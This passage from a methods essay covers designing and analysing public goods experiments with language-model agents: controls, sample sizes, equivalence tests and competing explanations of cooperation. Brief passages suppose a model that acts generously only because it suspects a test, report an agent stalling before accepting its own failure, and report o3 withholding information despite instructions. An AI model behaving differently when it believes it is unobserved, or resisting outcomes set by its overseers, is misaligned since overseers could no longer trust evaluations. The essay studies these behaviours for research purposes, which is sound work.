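earnings (shown minus withheld): (−8 − 10 − 6 − 8) / 4 = −8 points

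In the cooperative open game with earnings shown, the model contributes 60% of its endowment. It contributes 47% when its partners receive a fixed payment, so only 13 points of the 60% depend on someone benefiting. An experimenter who ran only the first condition would miss this. Changing the wording affects contributions about twice as much as changing whether partners benefit.

Showing earnings lowers contributions by an average of 9 points when partners can benefit and 7 points when they cannot. Most of the drop therefore occurs even when generosity could help no one, so disappointed generosity is unlikely to explain it. Payoff-based learning is a more likely explanation, though the agent may also be inferring its partners' contributions from its earnings and matching them. Varying whether the agent sees those contributions, as Burton-Chellew and Guérin did, would help distinguish these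 two explanations but would double the number of open conditions to 16.

### Why the effects are not fixed shares

The model's contributions in this example can't be split into a percentage that comes from concern for others and a percentage that comes from wording, because the factors interact. The beneficiary effect averages 14 points under cooperative wording and 11 under neutral wording.

Among the conditions with earnings shown, the model contributes least (24%) with neutral wording and no beneficiaries, and most (60%) with cooperative wording and beneficiaries. There are two ways to divide this gap of 36 percentage points.

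| Order of changes | Due to beneficiaries | Due to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Add beneficiaries, then change the wording | 10 | 26 |
| Change the wording, then add beneficiaries | 13 | 23 |

Beneficiaries account for 28% of the gap in one order and 36% in the other, and neither figure is more correct. The experimenter should report the beneficiary effect under each wording and use the average only as a summary of these conditions.

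Limits on contributions can also create interactions. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a community project, o1-mini's rate of free riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, while Llama-3.3-70B's stayed at zero. Llama was already contributing 93.5% of its tokens, so it had almost no room to become more cooperative, and these results may not show a difference in how the models respond to wording.

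### What the black box adds

The eight open conditions all tell the agent how contributions affect its earnings, while in the black box the agent has to find this out for itself. The black box needs neutral wording because the word "Teamwork" would reveal the group, so it should be compared with the neutral conditions that show earnings. Subtracting the black box's 25% from the headline 60% would mix the effects of wording, the payoff rule, the group and the beneficiaries.

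With neutral wording, the model contributes 34% in the open game and puts 25% into the box. It contributes 24% in the control with known rules and fixed payments, which splits the 9-point difference into two steps. Telling the agent the rule and introducing partners who cannot gain lowers its contribution by 1 point, and then letting the partners gain raises it by 10.

If the control had been 10%, the same 9-point gap would have been the net result of a 15-point drop and a 24-point rise. An experimenter who ran only the open game and the black box could not distinguish the two cases.

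The box also helps to interpret the control. Burton-Chellew and West point out that people who contribute when playing with computers may want to help even a computer. An agent might likewise contribute 24% out of politeness to partners who cannot gain. But the model puts 25% into the box, where it sees no partners, so politeness is a less likely explanation. It remains possible, because an agent may put coins into the box for a different reason, such as not having fully learned that doing so loses money.

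### How one missing condition limits a conclusion

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) argues that cooperation is a problem only for agents whose interests can conflict, and that a model trained to predict text has nothing at stake in the social situations it simulates. It also reports a pilot experiment on whether lasting consequences change how models behave.

The pilot had 540 agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro. Groups of four drew materials from a shared stock for eight periods. In condition A, the prompt described payoffs that did not carry over from one period to the next. In condition B, each agent had a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 units in operating costs every period, and left the game permanently if its reserve ran out. In a third condition, the prompt told the story without saying what happened to the materials.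 After the game, the agents stated how much they would take for each possible average amount taken by the others.

When the others took little, Llama agents in condition B planned to take 12.1 units less than those in condition A, and Nova agents planned to take 8.8 less. Claude's plans did not differ detectably between conditions. These results alone do not establish that having something to lose changed the behaviour of Llama and Nova.

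Condition B adds a calculation, a balance that carries over, a display of that balance, and the threat of removal all at once. Llama agents in condition B planned to take about 18 units, a little more than the 13.75 per period they needed to survive. An agent could choose such an amount just by solving the arithmetic in its prompt. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this and name the missing control, a condition A′ with the same arithmetic and feedback but no removal.

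If Llama agents in A′ also planned to take about 18 units, the threat of removal would not be needed to explain the change. If they planned to take 30 or more, as in condition A, that would suggest the threat contributed to the change. The existing data are consistent with both outcomes, so the pilot supports only the conclusion that the four additions together changed the plans of two of the three models. Condition A′ would isolate the effect of the threat but would not separate the effects of the other three additions.

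The pilot had another problem that a further control could not fix. The program always granted requests in full, and the stock could never run out for good, so no agent could affect another's outcome. None of the agents planned to take the maximum regardless of what the others took, but they had nothing to free ride on. Downes and colleagues say that the pilot therefore tests sensitivity to lasting consequences rather than cooperation.

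Removal also changed which agents answered the final questions. Between 22% and 32% of the agents in condition B had run out of reserves by then, and these agents had taken the least. A public goods experiment can have the same selection problem if one prompt produces more unusable replies than another. The experimenter should report how many runs each condition lost, then repeat the comparison twice, once with the missing contributions set to zero and once with them set to the full endowment.

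### What counts as one observation

If four live agents play 16 rounds together, they make 64 contributions, but these are not independent, because each agent sees its own earlier choices and is affected by its partners' choices. Lin distinguishes a single response from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing the experimenter samples or assigns independently. Treating responses as independent units is called pseudoreplication, and it makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

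The design effect measures how much information the dependence removes. If a run contains *k* observations and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, then

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*

With 64 contributions and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 32.5, so the run gives about as much information as two independent contributions. The simplest remedy is to average the contributions in each run and analyse the averages. Burton-Chellew and Guérin did this with people, reducing the 616 participants to 154 groups, but noted that participants who received no feedback counted as independent because they could not influence each other.

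*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of one model remain comparable after they interact. Eight copies of a Qwen model discussed a budget for 30 rounds and took a short personality questionnaire before and after. Summed over five traits, their answers shifted by about 0.9 points more than those of copies that received the same briefing but had no discussion. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, however many agents it contains.

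The conclusion is sound for public goods games, where one agent's contribution affects the others' payoffs, but the experiment gives it only moderate support. Copies that wrote privately for the same number of calls showed about three quarters of the extra shift, which means much of it did not require a partner. A shift in the average also doesn't establish that agents in the same run resemble each other. The correlation that measures this resemblance directly was between −0.08 and 0.13, which gives a design effect of at most 1.91.

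Recorded co-players simplify the count, because each run contains only one agent that can respond. The experimenter should still use many recordings, because if every run replays the same session, the results may depend on what happened in that session. Using each recording once in each of the nine conditions also allows matched comparisons. Separate calls are independent only if the software generates a new reply each time. Lin notes that some custom research software returns a stored reply when a prompt is repeated.

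An experiment with many agents may still have few runs per condition. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes a factorial public goods experiment with 1,080 agents in 108 sessions of ten, which gives three sessions for each of 36 conditions. An exact permutation test of two conditions compares the observed difference with the difference under every possible division of their six sessions into two groups of three. There are only 20 such divisions, so the two-sided *p*-value cannot fall below 0.10, and no comparison of two single conditions can reach the usual 5% threshold on that test. Tests of average effects can use many more sessions, such as 54 on each side when comparing public with anonymous contributions.

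### Variation across paraphrases and models

Each run also uses one version of the prompt, and every version should appear in all eight open conditions. The simplest analysis is to calculate the beneficiary effect for each version and then test whether the average effect is above zero. This treats the versions, rather than the runs, as the sample.

A mixed-effects model uses the individual runs and estimates both kinds of variation together. Lin recommends including a separate term for each item when the same items appear in several conditions. For this experiment, the model should also let the beneficiary effect vary between versions of the prompt. Otherwise it would let average contributions differ between prompts but assume that beneficiaries have the same effect in all of them.

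Models are harder to treat as a sample because few studies test enough of them. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as describing only those models. Even with 11 to 20 models as the independent units, tests give false positives 8 to 12% of the time instead of the nominal 5%, according to *GYROval* (2026).

A small panel of models can also miss a problem. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, changing the persona format barely affected cooperation in DeepSeek V3.2 but shifted it by about 77 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experimenter should therefore report the nine conditions separately for each model and version, along with the dates of the runs.

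### How many runs are needed

The calculation starts with the smallest difference that would matter. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, recommend choosing this on substantive grounds and using a pilot only to estimate variability. Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, and contributions vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15. For two conditions of equal size, *Statistical primer* gives the formula

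*n* = 2 × *σ*² × (1.960 + 0.842)² / *d*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation and *d* is the difference. The value 1.960 comes from a two-sided 5% test, and 0.842 from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is

*n* = 2 × 225 × 7.85 / 25 = 141.3

so each condition needs 142 runs. All nine conditions need 1,278 runs, or 20,448 model calls if each run has one agent and 16 rounds.

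This number applies to a comparison of two conditions, such as 60% against 47%. The average beneficiary effect is estimated from all eight open conditions, so 36 runs in each would be enough to detect an effect of 5 points. Detecting interactions takes many more runs. In the example, the beneficiary effect is 3 points larger under cooperative wording, and detecting a difference that small would take 393 runs per condition.

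The number of runs needed depends even more on the assumed standard deviation. Some models contribute either everything or nothing. If such a model contributes everything in 60% of runs, the standard deviation is 49 points, and comparing two conditions takes about 1,500 runs in each. Models whose contributions hardly vary need far fewer runs.

Variation between prompts further increases the number of runs needed. If the beneficiary effect varies across ten prompt versions with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the average effect at 142 runs per condition rises from 1.8 to 2.2 points, and power falls from 80% to roughly 63%. With 20 versions, about 190 runs per condition would restore the original power.

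For groups of live agents, the sample size calculation has to include the design effect. If the standard deviation of 15 refers to individual agents and the correlation between two agents in a group of four is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. Each condition then needs 68 groups, rather than the 36 you would get by dividing 142 agents into groups of four.

Nine conditions allow 36 pairwise comparisons. If the conditions did not truly differ, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average. Lin recommends naming one or a few main comparisons before collecting data, correcting for the number of tests among them, and labelling the rest exploratory. The average beneficiary effect is the natural main comparison for this experiment.

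### When the claim is that there is no difference

Some of the most interesting possible results are claims of no difference, such as that a model contributes as much when nobody benefits as when others do. A non-significant test cannot support such a claim, since a small experiment may fail to detect even a large effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point, "Detection is not certification", in a study of whether compressed models match their originals.

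An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen margin, say 5 points, in either direction. The experimenter sets the margin in advance. The test amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). An ordinary test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes.

| | Interval lies within the margin | Interval extends beyond the margin |
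|---|---|---|
| Not significantly different from zero | Equivalent | Undetermined |
| Significantly different from zero | A real difference, but too small to matter | A real difference that may matter |

The constructed example contains a claim of this kind. The model puts 25% into the black box and contributes 24% when it knows the rule but nobody benefits. With 142 runs per condition and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 90% confidence interval for the difference is −1.9 to 3.9 points. The two conditions are therefore equivalent within a margin of 5 points but not within 3.

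The same calculation casts doubt on Burton-Chellew and West's conclusion that researchers can use either hidden people or hidden programs. In the easiest setting, the average final inputs were 3.0 and 4.7 coins, with standard errors of 0.57 and 0.90. A normal approximation gives a 90% interval for the difference from about −0.1 to 3.5 coins. The intervals for the two harder settings extend to about −3 coins. With a margin of 2 coins, a tenth of the endowment, all three comparisons are undetermined.

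The margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the gaps between its better and worse groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7. In a public goods experiment, a margin of 5 points would be too wide if the expected beneficiary effect were only 6 points.

Equivalence tests also need slightly more data. If the true difference is zero, Lakens's formula gives 155 runs per condition for a margin of 5 points and 429 for a margin of 3 points, with the same standard deviation and power.

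### From results to conclusions

The experimenter should decide what each pattern of results would mean before seeing the data. In this table, "higher" means the confidence interval excludes zero, and "equal" means the conditions passed an equivalence test. The conclusions apply only to the tested models, prompts and payoffs.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Contributions are higher with beneficiaries under both wordings | The agent contributes more when others gain; the motive remains open |
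| They are higher with beneficiaries only under cooperative wording | The response to others' gains depends on the wording |
| Contributions are well above zero and equal with and without beneficiaries | Others' gains make no difference large enough to matter |
| The beneficiary effect is not significant, but its interval extends beyond the margin | Undetermined; the experiment needs more runs or more prompts |
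| Contributions are near 0% or 100% in every condition | The conditions leave no room to detect an effect |
| Showing earnings lowers contributions by equal amounts with and without beneficiaries | The drop does not depend on others gaining; the agent may be learning from payoffs or following its partners |
| The open game equals the black box, but the control with known rules is lower | The match is misleading; hiding the rule hid a beneficiary effect |
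| The open game, the black box and the control with known rules are all equal | Average contributions give no evidence of concern for others |
| The open game is higher than the black box, with no other control | The gap may come from the rule, the group or the beneficiaries |
| The beneficiary effect reverses between prompts or models | No general conclusion; report each prompt or model separately |

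## What a remaining difference says about the agent

Suppose a model contributes 34% of its endowment when its partners keep their returns and 24% when they receive a fixed payment, and the gap appears under every paraphrase. The experimenter can then make a claim about behaviour, that this model contributes more when others gain. A claim about motive goes further, because it is about what produces the gap. Contributions cannot settle a claim about experience, such as that the model feels sympathy, because a program of a few lines could produce a gap like this by checking whether the partners gain and adding 2 coins if they do.

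### Five explanations of the gap

The agent may have a stable preference for others' welfare. Economists use "preference" to mean a regular pattern of trade-offs, without assuming feelings. If a single weight *w* on coins in other players' accounts predicts the agent's choices across payoffs, wordings and games, then saying that the agent values others' earnings is shorter and more useful than listing separate habits.

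Imitation of human text could produce the same gap. People contribute more with human partners than with computers that cannot gain, and the human writing a model is trained to predict contains many cases of people helping only when it does good. The model could follow this pattern without recognising the particular game. People also learn kindness partly by example, so imitation that extended correctly to every new case would be hard to tell from a preference.

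Developers also train models to give replies that people approve of. People tend to approve of generosity that helps somebody, but have little reason to approve of contributing coins when the partners' pay is fixed. This training could therefore produce the gap between the two conditions, as well as high contributions in both.

A model that suspects it is being tested may contribute to pass the test. Contributing is an obvious way to look good when others gain from it, but not in the fixed-payment version. Such a model might stop contributing once it believed that nobody was checking.

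Finally, an agent may reason that similar agents will choose alike. If its partners are copies of it, they should reason the same way, so it compares everyone contributing with no one contributing, and even a selfish agent prefers that everyone contribute. Paying partners a fixed amount weakens this reasoning, because they no longer face the same decision as the agent and may choose differently.

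Cooperation outside games has the same competing explanations. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a large group of OpenAI agents in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the agents first stalled and then agreed to an experiment that would end in its own failure, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests that such agents may have been agreeable, followed examples of self-sacrifice in human text, or learned from training that rewards a shared result.

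| Explanation | What should change the gap |
|---|---|
| Preference for others' welfare | How much others gain and how much helping costs |
| Imitation of human text | How people usually behave in such a situation |
| Trained agreeableness | What a reader or partner seems to want |
| Suspected test | How much the task looks like a test |
| Similar agents choosing alike | How similar the partners are, and whether the agent already knows their choices |

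### Changing the cost and the benefit separately

Raising *m* makes contributing both cheaper for the agent and more valuable to others. An experimenter can separate these effects by setting the partners' return separately from the agent's. In the design below, the agent gets back 0.4 coins for each coin it contributes, so contributing a coin costs it 0.6 coins, and each of its three partners receives *b* coins. Contributing is worthwhile to an agent with weight *w* if 3 × *w* × *b* is more than 0.6.

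| Each partner's gain per coin (*b*) | Agent's cost | Partners' total gain | *w* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed payment) | 0.6 | 0 | no value is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.25 |

The agent's own payoffs are the same in every row, so neither payoff-based learning nor mistakes about its own earnings would lead it to contribute more as *b* rises.

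The experimenter then repeats the design with a lower cost. If the agent gets back 0.7 coins for each coin it contributes, instead of 0.4, each contribution costs it 0.3 coins instead of 0.6, and every threshold halves. Suppose an agent starts contributing at *b* = 0.8 when the cost is 0.6, which puts its *w* between 0.25 and 0.5. At the lower cost, it should start at *b* = 0.4. If it starts at 0.2, or still starts only at 0.8, no single weight fits its choices.

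An agent that puts a constant weight on others' payoffs would contribute everything or nothing. Models often contribute intermediate amounts, so the experimenter would look for a gap in contributions that widens as the benefit grows and narrows as the cost rises. A gap of 2 coins at both *b* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8 would suggest that the model responds to the mere mention of a beneficiary. A gap that grows with *b* is better evidence of a preference, though an agreeable or imitative model might also give more where giving does more good.

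### Making help free

If helping costs nothing, even a very small concern for others is reason enough to help. The experimenter can remove the cost by returning every coin the agent contributes in full, while still paying the partners 0.4 for each one. A selfish agent is then indifferent between all amounts, so the experimenter also needs the fixed-payment version to find out how much the agent contributes when its choice doesn't affect anyone's payment.

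In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied help that cost the helper nothing, in a different setting. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information, and each needed four particular pieces to complete a task and earn $10,000. An agent could send a piece to another agent and still keep it. The prompt told the agents to maximise the system's total revenue and to cooperate. A scripted policy completed 204 tasks over 20 rounds by always asking, sharing and submitting.

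To find out why models fell short of this, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. When it answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the scripted policy's total.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
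|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but mostly failed at asking and submitting, which makes it look uncooperative without automation. OpenAI's o3 could do the work but withheld information. Explicit withholding or bargaining appeared in 39.3% of o3's private notes and in none of those by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One of o3's notes called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the scripted policy's.

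The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 94.6% of requests when nothing was automated, yet automating the requests cut its output from 50.4% to 17.2%. A fixed unwillingness to share would not explain this drop, which may have been a response to the number or form of the automatic requests.

Withholding free help is fairly strong evidence against a general concern for others. In o3's case it also counts against simple agreeableness, since the prompt asked for cooperation. Sharing is much weaker evidence for such concern, because Gemini and Claude were following the prompt. Their sharing would be more informative with a neutral prompt, and in a version where the recipient gains nothing from the information.

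### Partners that are likely to choose alike

In an ordinary game, where all players face the same payoffs, changing the costs and benefits cannot show whether an agent cares about others or expects its partners to choose as it does. Suppose each partner copies the agent's choice with probability *s* and otherwise does what it would have done anyway. As with correlated copies in a live black box, a selfish agent then expects to gain by contributing when *s* is above (1 − *m*) / (*m* × (*n* − 1)). An agent that expects no copying but gives weight *w* to others' coins contributes when *w* is above the same threshold. With four players and *m* = 0.4, the threshold is one half.

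Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and collected ten decisions at each level. In their one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. A selfish player who expects the other to match its choice with probability *s*, and otherwise to defect, earns an average of 2*s* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate when *s* is above 50%.

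When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change happening by 60 to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at 100%. At 100%, it sometimes reasoned that two identical players would both see that defection is the better choice.

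When Kundu and colleagues made cooperation more valuable to the other player, the threshold fell to 20% or lower. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 reached nearly full cooperation at similarity levels of 10 to 30%. The models' reasoning consistently referred to their own payoffs and hardly mentioned combined welfare. The prompt had told them to maximise their own points, so their reasoning is little evidence of what they would value without that goal. But the results show that a model can cooperate, and respond sensibly to the benefits of cooperation, while reasoning about its own score.

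The effect was weaker in a public goods game with three players and *m* = 0.5. Gemini still cooperated at high rates at 60% similarity and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42% and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each of two partners matches the agent half the time, both do so only a quarter of the time. That shouldn't matter to an agent that calculates its payoff carefully, because each partner's contribution adds to the payoff separately and the threshold is still 50%. The models may have found the payoff harder to calculate in this game, or they may not have been calculating it.

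Other results suggest that the word "similar" itself had some effect. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. An experimenter who varies similarity therefore needs a meaningless score as a control.

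In a public goods game, the experimenter can also remove the uncertainty about partners that this reasoning needs by stating their total contribution, such as 30 coins. Saying only that the partners have already committed their contributions is not enough, because an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents can apply this to choices they made yesterday. If a beneficiary gap remains when the total is stated, it is hard to attribute to this kind of reasoning, provided the agent has understood the statement.

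### Where human habits do nobody any good

To separate imitation from a preference, an experimenter needs situations in which people usually do something other than what would most benefit others. In games with *m* above 1, for example, contributing pays everybody, but people still start by keeping about a third of their coins. A model that understands the rules and values both its own and others' earnings should contribute everything in these games, while a model that copies people should hold some back.

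Comparing group averages with human averages is a poor test of imitation, because the same average can come from very different individual behaviour. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment in which each player plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They called the actions GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder to recognise. They compared nine open-weight models and studied in detail the one whose average cooperation came closest to people's, a Llama 4 model, so some of the agreement in averages comes from that selection.

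On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals. The Llama agents averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. As in the human groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But after an agent had defected, the relation between its next choice and its neighbours' cooperation was the opposite of that found in people. Making 20% of the agents choose at random brought some results closer to the human data, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people.

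These agents were evidently not reproducing individual people, but they could still have been imitating a typical person, since agents that all imitate the same average would differ from one another less than people do.

The individual runs behind a beneficiary gap can also help explain it. An average gap of 2 coins may mean that the model gives 2 more coins in every run, or that one run in ten switches from 0 coins to 20. In the second case, the model may be reading the prompt in two different ways, and no single weight on others' earnings would describe its behavior.

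### Audiences and suspected tests

An agreeable model should contribute more when somebody will see what it did. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* offers some evidence of this. In groups of ten playing ten rounds with *m* = 0.3, agents saw either every member's contribution or only the group average, and contributions held up better when individual contributions were visible. The paper singles out GPT-4.1, which gave more than it expected others to give only when individual contributions were visible and two members were programs that always gave everything. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, a trained tendency to say or do what others seem to want.

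In a repeated game, even a selfish agent has a reason to contribute when its partners can see what it gives, because they can respond in later rounds. A cleaner test therefore needs a single round. In one version, the program shows the agent's contribution to its partners after they have all decided, and in the other it never does. Partners can't respond in either version, so if who benefits affects the agent's contribution only when partners will see it, that would suggest a concern for approval.

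A further test is to have a bystander who gains nothing either way ask the agent to contribute or to keep its coins, both when the partners benefit and when they don't. An agreeable model should follow the request in all four cases. If the agent still helps partners who benefit when the bystander asks it not to, agreeableness towards whoever is speaking is not enough to explain the gap.

The audience in the GPT-4.1 experiment was other players, so the experiment does not test whether a model behaves well because it suspects it is being evaluated. To test this, the experimenter can add a sentence to half of the prompts in each condition saying, truthfully, that researchers are studying how the model treats others. If the beneficiary gap is much larger with the sentence, some of the model's generosity depends on believing that it is being evaluated. An unchanged gap is less informative, because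 the model may have assumed it was being evaluated even without the sentence.

To help with this, the experimenter could ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether it suspects a test. But they shouldn't simply compare suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones, because whatever made the model suspicious in one run may also have changed its contribution.

### Intervening on internal features

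In all of these tests, researchers infer causes from the model's choices. With an open-weight model, they can also change its internal activity and see whether its choices change. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many features that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

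The model played a dictator game, dividing $100 between itself and an anonymous recipient who had no say. It gave 46.4% when the prompt assigned it no personality, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when it was called selfish. The researchers selected 2,048 features, 0.024% of the total, that distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one across nine pairs of wordings.

They then ran the generous prompt but replaced some features' activity with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 328 randomly chosen features from among the selected features with no clear link to reasoning or quick judgements lowered it by 0.6 points.

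In another test, the researchers combined the differences in the model's activity between generous and selfish prompts into one pattern, then added it to the activity under a neutral prompt. This raised contributions in a public goods game. In a trust game, where an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% of the endowment. Subtracting the pattern lowered public goods contributions and cut the average investment to 2.8%. Answers to three numerical puzzles barely changed, so the pattern did not just raise or lower every number the model gave.

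This is good evidence that the model had not memorised a separate answer for each game, but much weaker evidence that the pattern represents other people's welfare. The model gave almost the same amount under the neutral and generous prompts, so most of the contrast came from telling it to be selfish, and the pattern may partly encode playing a selfish character. The selected features also made words such as "split", "equal", "zero" and "minimal" more likely, and these could describe an amount to hand over whether or not anyone gains from it.

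This experiment also lacks a condition in which contributions benefit no other player. Suppose the added pattern raises contributions from 34% to 54% when partners gain from them, and from 24% to 44% when partners receive a fixed payment. The pattern adds 20 points in both conditions and leaves the 10-point gap between them unchanged, so it increases giving in general. If contributions with the fixed payment stayed at 24%, the pattern's effect would depend on others gaining. Even then, the intervention can locate a cause inside the model without showing how it got there, and the model could have acquired that dependence from human text or from training for approval.

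### Whether the behaviour carries over to other tasks

A stable preference should also appear outside the game in which the experimenter found it. After the ten rounds in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, each agent played a single round with "9 new strangers" and no programmed contributors, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Earlier play with generous programs did not significantly change how much agents gave. GPT-4.1 gave very little, except after games with visible contributions and two generous programs. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and Gemini-2.5-Flash remained highly generous.

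The study concludes that most agents returned to self-interest because they had never adopted a cooperative norm. That explanation fits GPT-4.1 better than the other two models. The final round also removed most of the record the agents could have learned from and any hope of a return, so a drop in contributions there doesn't necessarily show why they contributed earlier. Which model an agent ran on predicted its giving in the last round better than its earlier experience did, so there may be lasting differences between models.

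*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) looked for such differences in more realistic work. The researchers measured how 41 open-weight models played six games, then had teams of each model analyse synthetic data and write scientific reports while drawing on a shared budget. Behaviour in the games predicted the results of 17,388 team runs after the researchers controlled for model size and benchmark scores.

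Greater generosity did not always predict better reports. Each additional standard deviation of giving to the group in the public goods game was associated with a report quality score 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but with accuracy 0.05 lower and completeness 0.27 lower. Models that made more effort in a game where the lowest effort determined everyone's reward wrote more accurate reports, but those reports were less complete and scored lower for quality. A general disposition to cooperate should have produced a more consistent pattern.

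The evidence is also weaker than the number of runs suggests, because each model has the same game scores in all of its runs, so the comparison rests on 41 models. Kumar and colleagues predicted the results with an equation that has no term for other lasting differences between models, which probably makes its intervals too narrow. They present the results as associations and don't claim that cooperative habits caused better reports.

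In one comparison, prompts that asked models to consider what other agents were thinking directly changed their behaviour, moving their play closer to the best outcome for the group. In the scientific task, the same kind of prompt improved completeness slightly but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

Neither study tested whether a response to others' gains carries over to other tasks, but the shared budget could be used to test this. In one condition, credits that a team saves would go to the next team, while in the other they would expire and the next team would receive a fixed amount. A model that saves more credits when another team can use them would show the same kind of gap as in the public goods game, in a task that looks much less like a test of generosity.
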